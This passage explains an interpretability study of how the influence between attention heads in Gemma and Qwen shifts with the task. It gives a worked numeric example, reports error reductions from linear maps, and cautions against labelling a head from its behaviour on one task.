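Mohapatra and Bassett also examined whether the task changes how one head influences another. On each prompt, they increased and decreased the output of the earlier head in the table along two directions and recorded how the later head's output changed. From these measurements they built two linear maps, one before the task-switching edit and one after it, that predict the later head's change from the earlier head's.

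Suppose each head's output is a single number, and raising the earlier head's output by 1 raises the later head's by 2 before the edit but by only 0.5 after it. The average of the two maps is 1.25. If a new fact raises the earlier head's output by 3 after the edit, the matching map predicts a change of 1.5 in the later head, while the average map predicts 3.75. If the real change is 1.4, the squared error is 0.01 for the matching map and about 5.5 for the average map.

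In the test, the researchers replaced the earlier head's output with the output it would have if one of the facts were different, then used linear maps to predict the later head's response. The map for the current task had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average map in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen. The Gemma result is good evidence that the relationship between the two heads depends on the task. In Qwen, even the map for the current task reduced the error by only about 19% compared with predicting no change, so a linear map describes that pair of heads poorly in either condition.

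In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on similar tasks and asked them whether two particular links were both present. If one link is absent, the other can't affect the answer. The researchers made the same change to the earlier head when a link could affect the answer and when it couldn't. The later head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the link could affect the answer. In Gemma, though, the effect came from only one of the two links and was slightly reversed for the other after subtracting the effect of random changes.

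These results make it risky to label a unit from its behaviour in a single task. Someone who studied L32H7 only on questions about Fact 1 would find that it responded strongly to that fact and hardly at all to the others, and might label it "the head for Fact 1". That label would be wrong once the question changed, but a broader one might still hold. Mohapatra and Bassett chose these heads partly because their outputs differed between true and false answers, so the heads may carry the answer to whichever question the model is answering. In that case, their function stays the same and only the relevant fact changes. Because the facts were in the prompt, the experiment can't show whether neurons that help recall stored facts, such as Ireland's capital, change roles in the same way.
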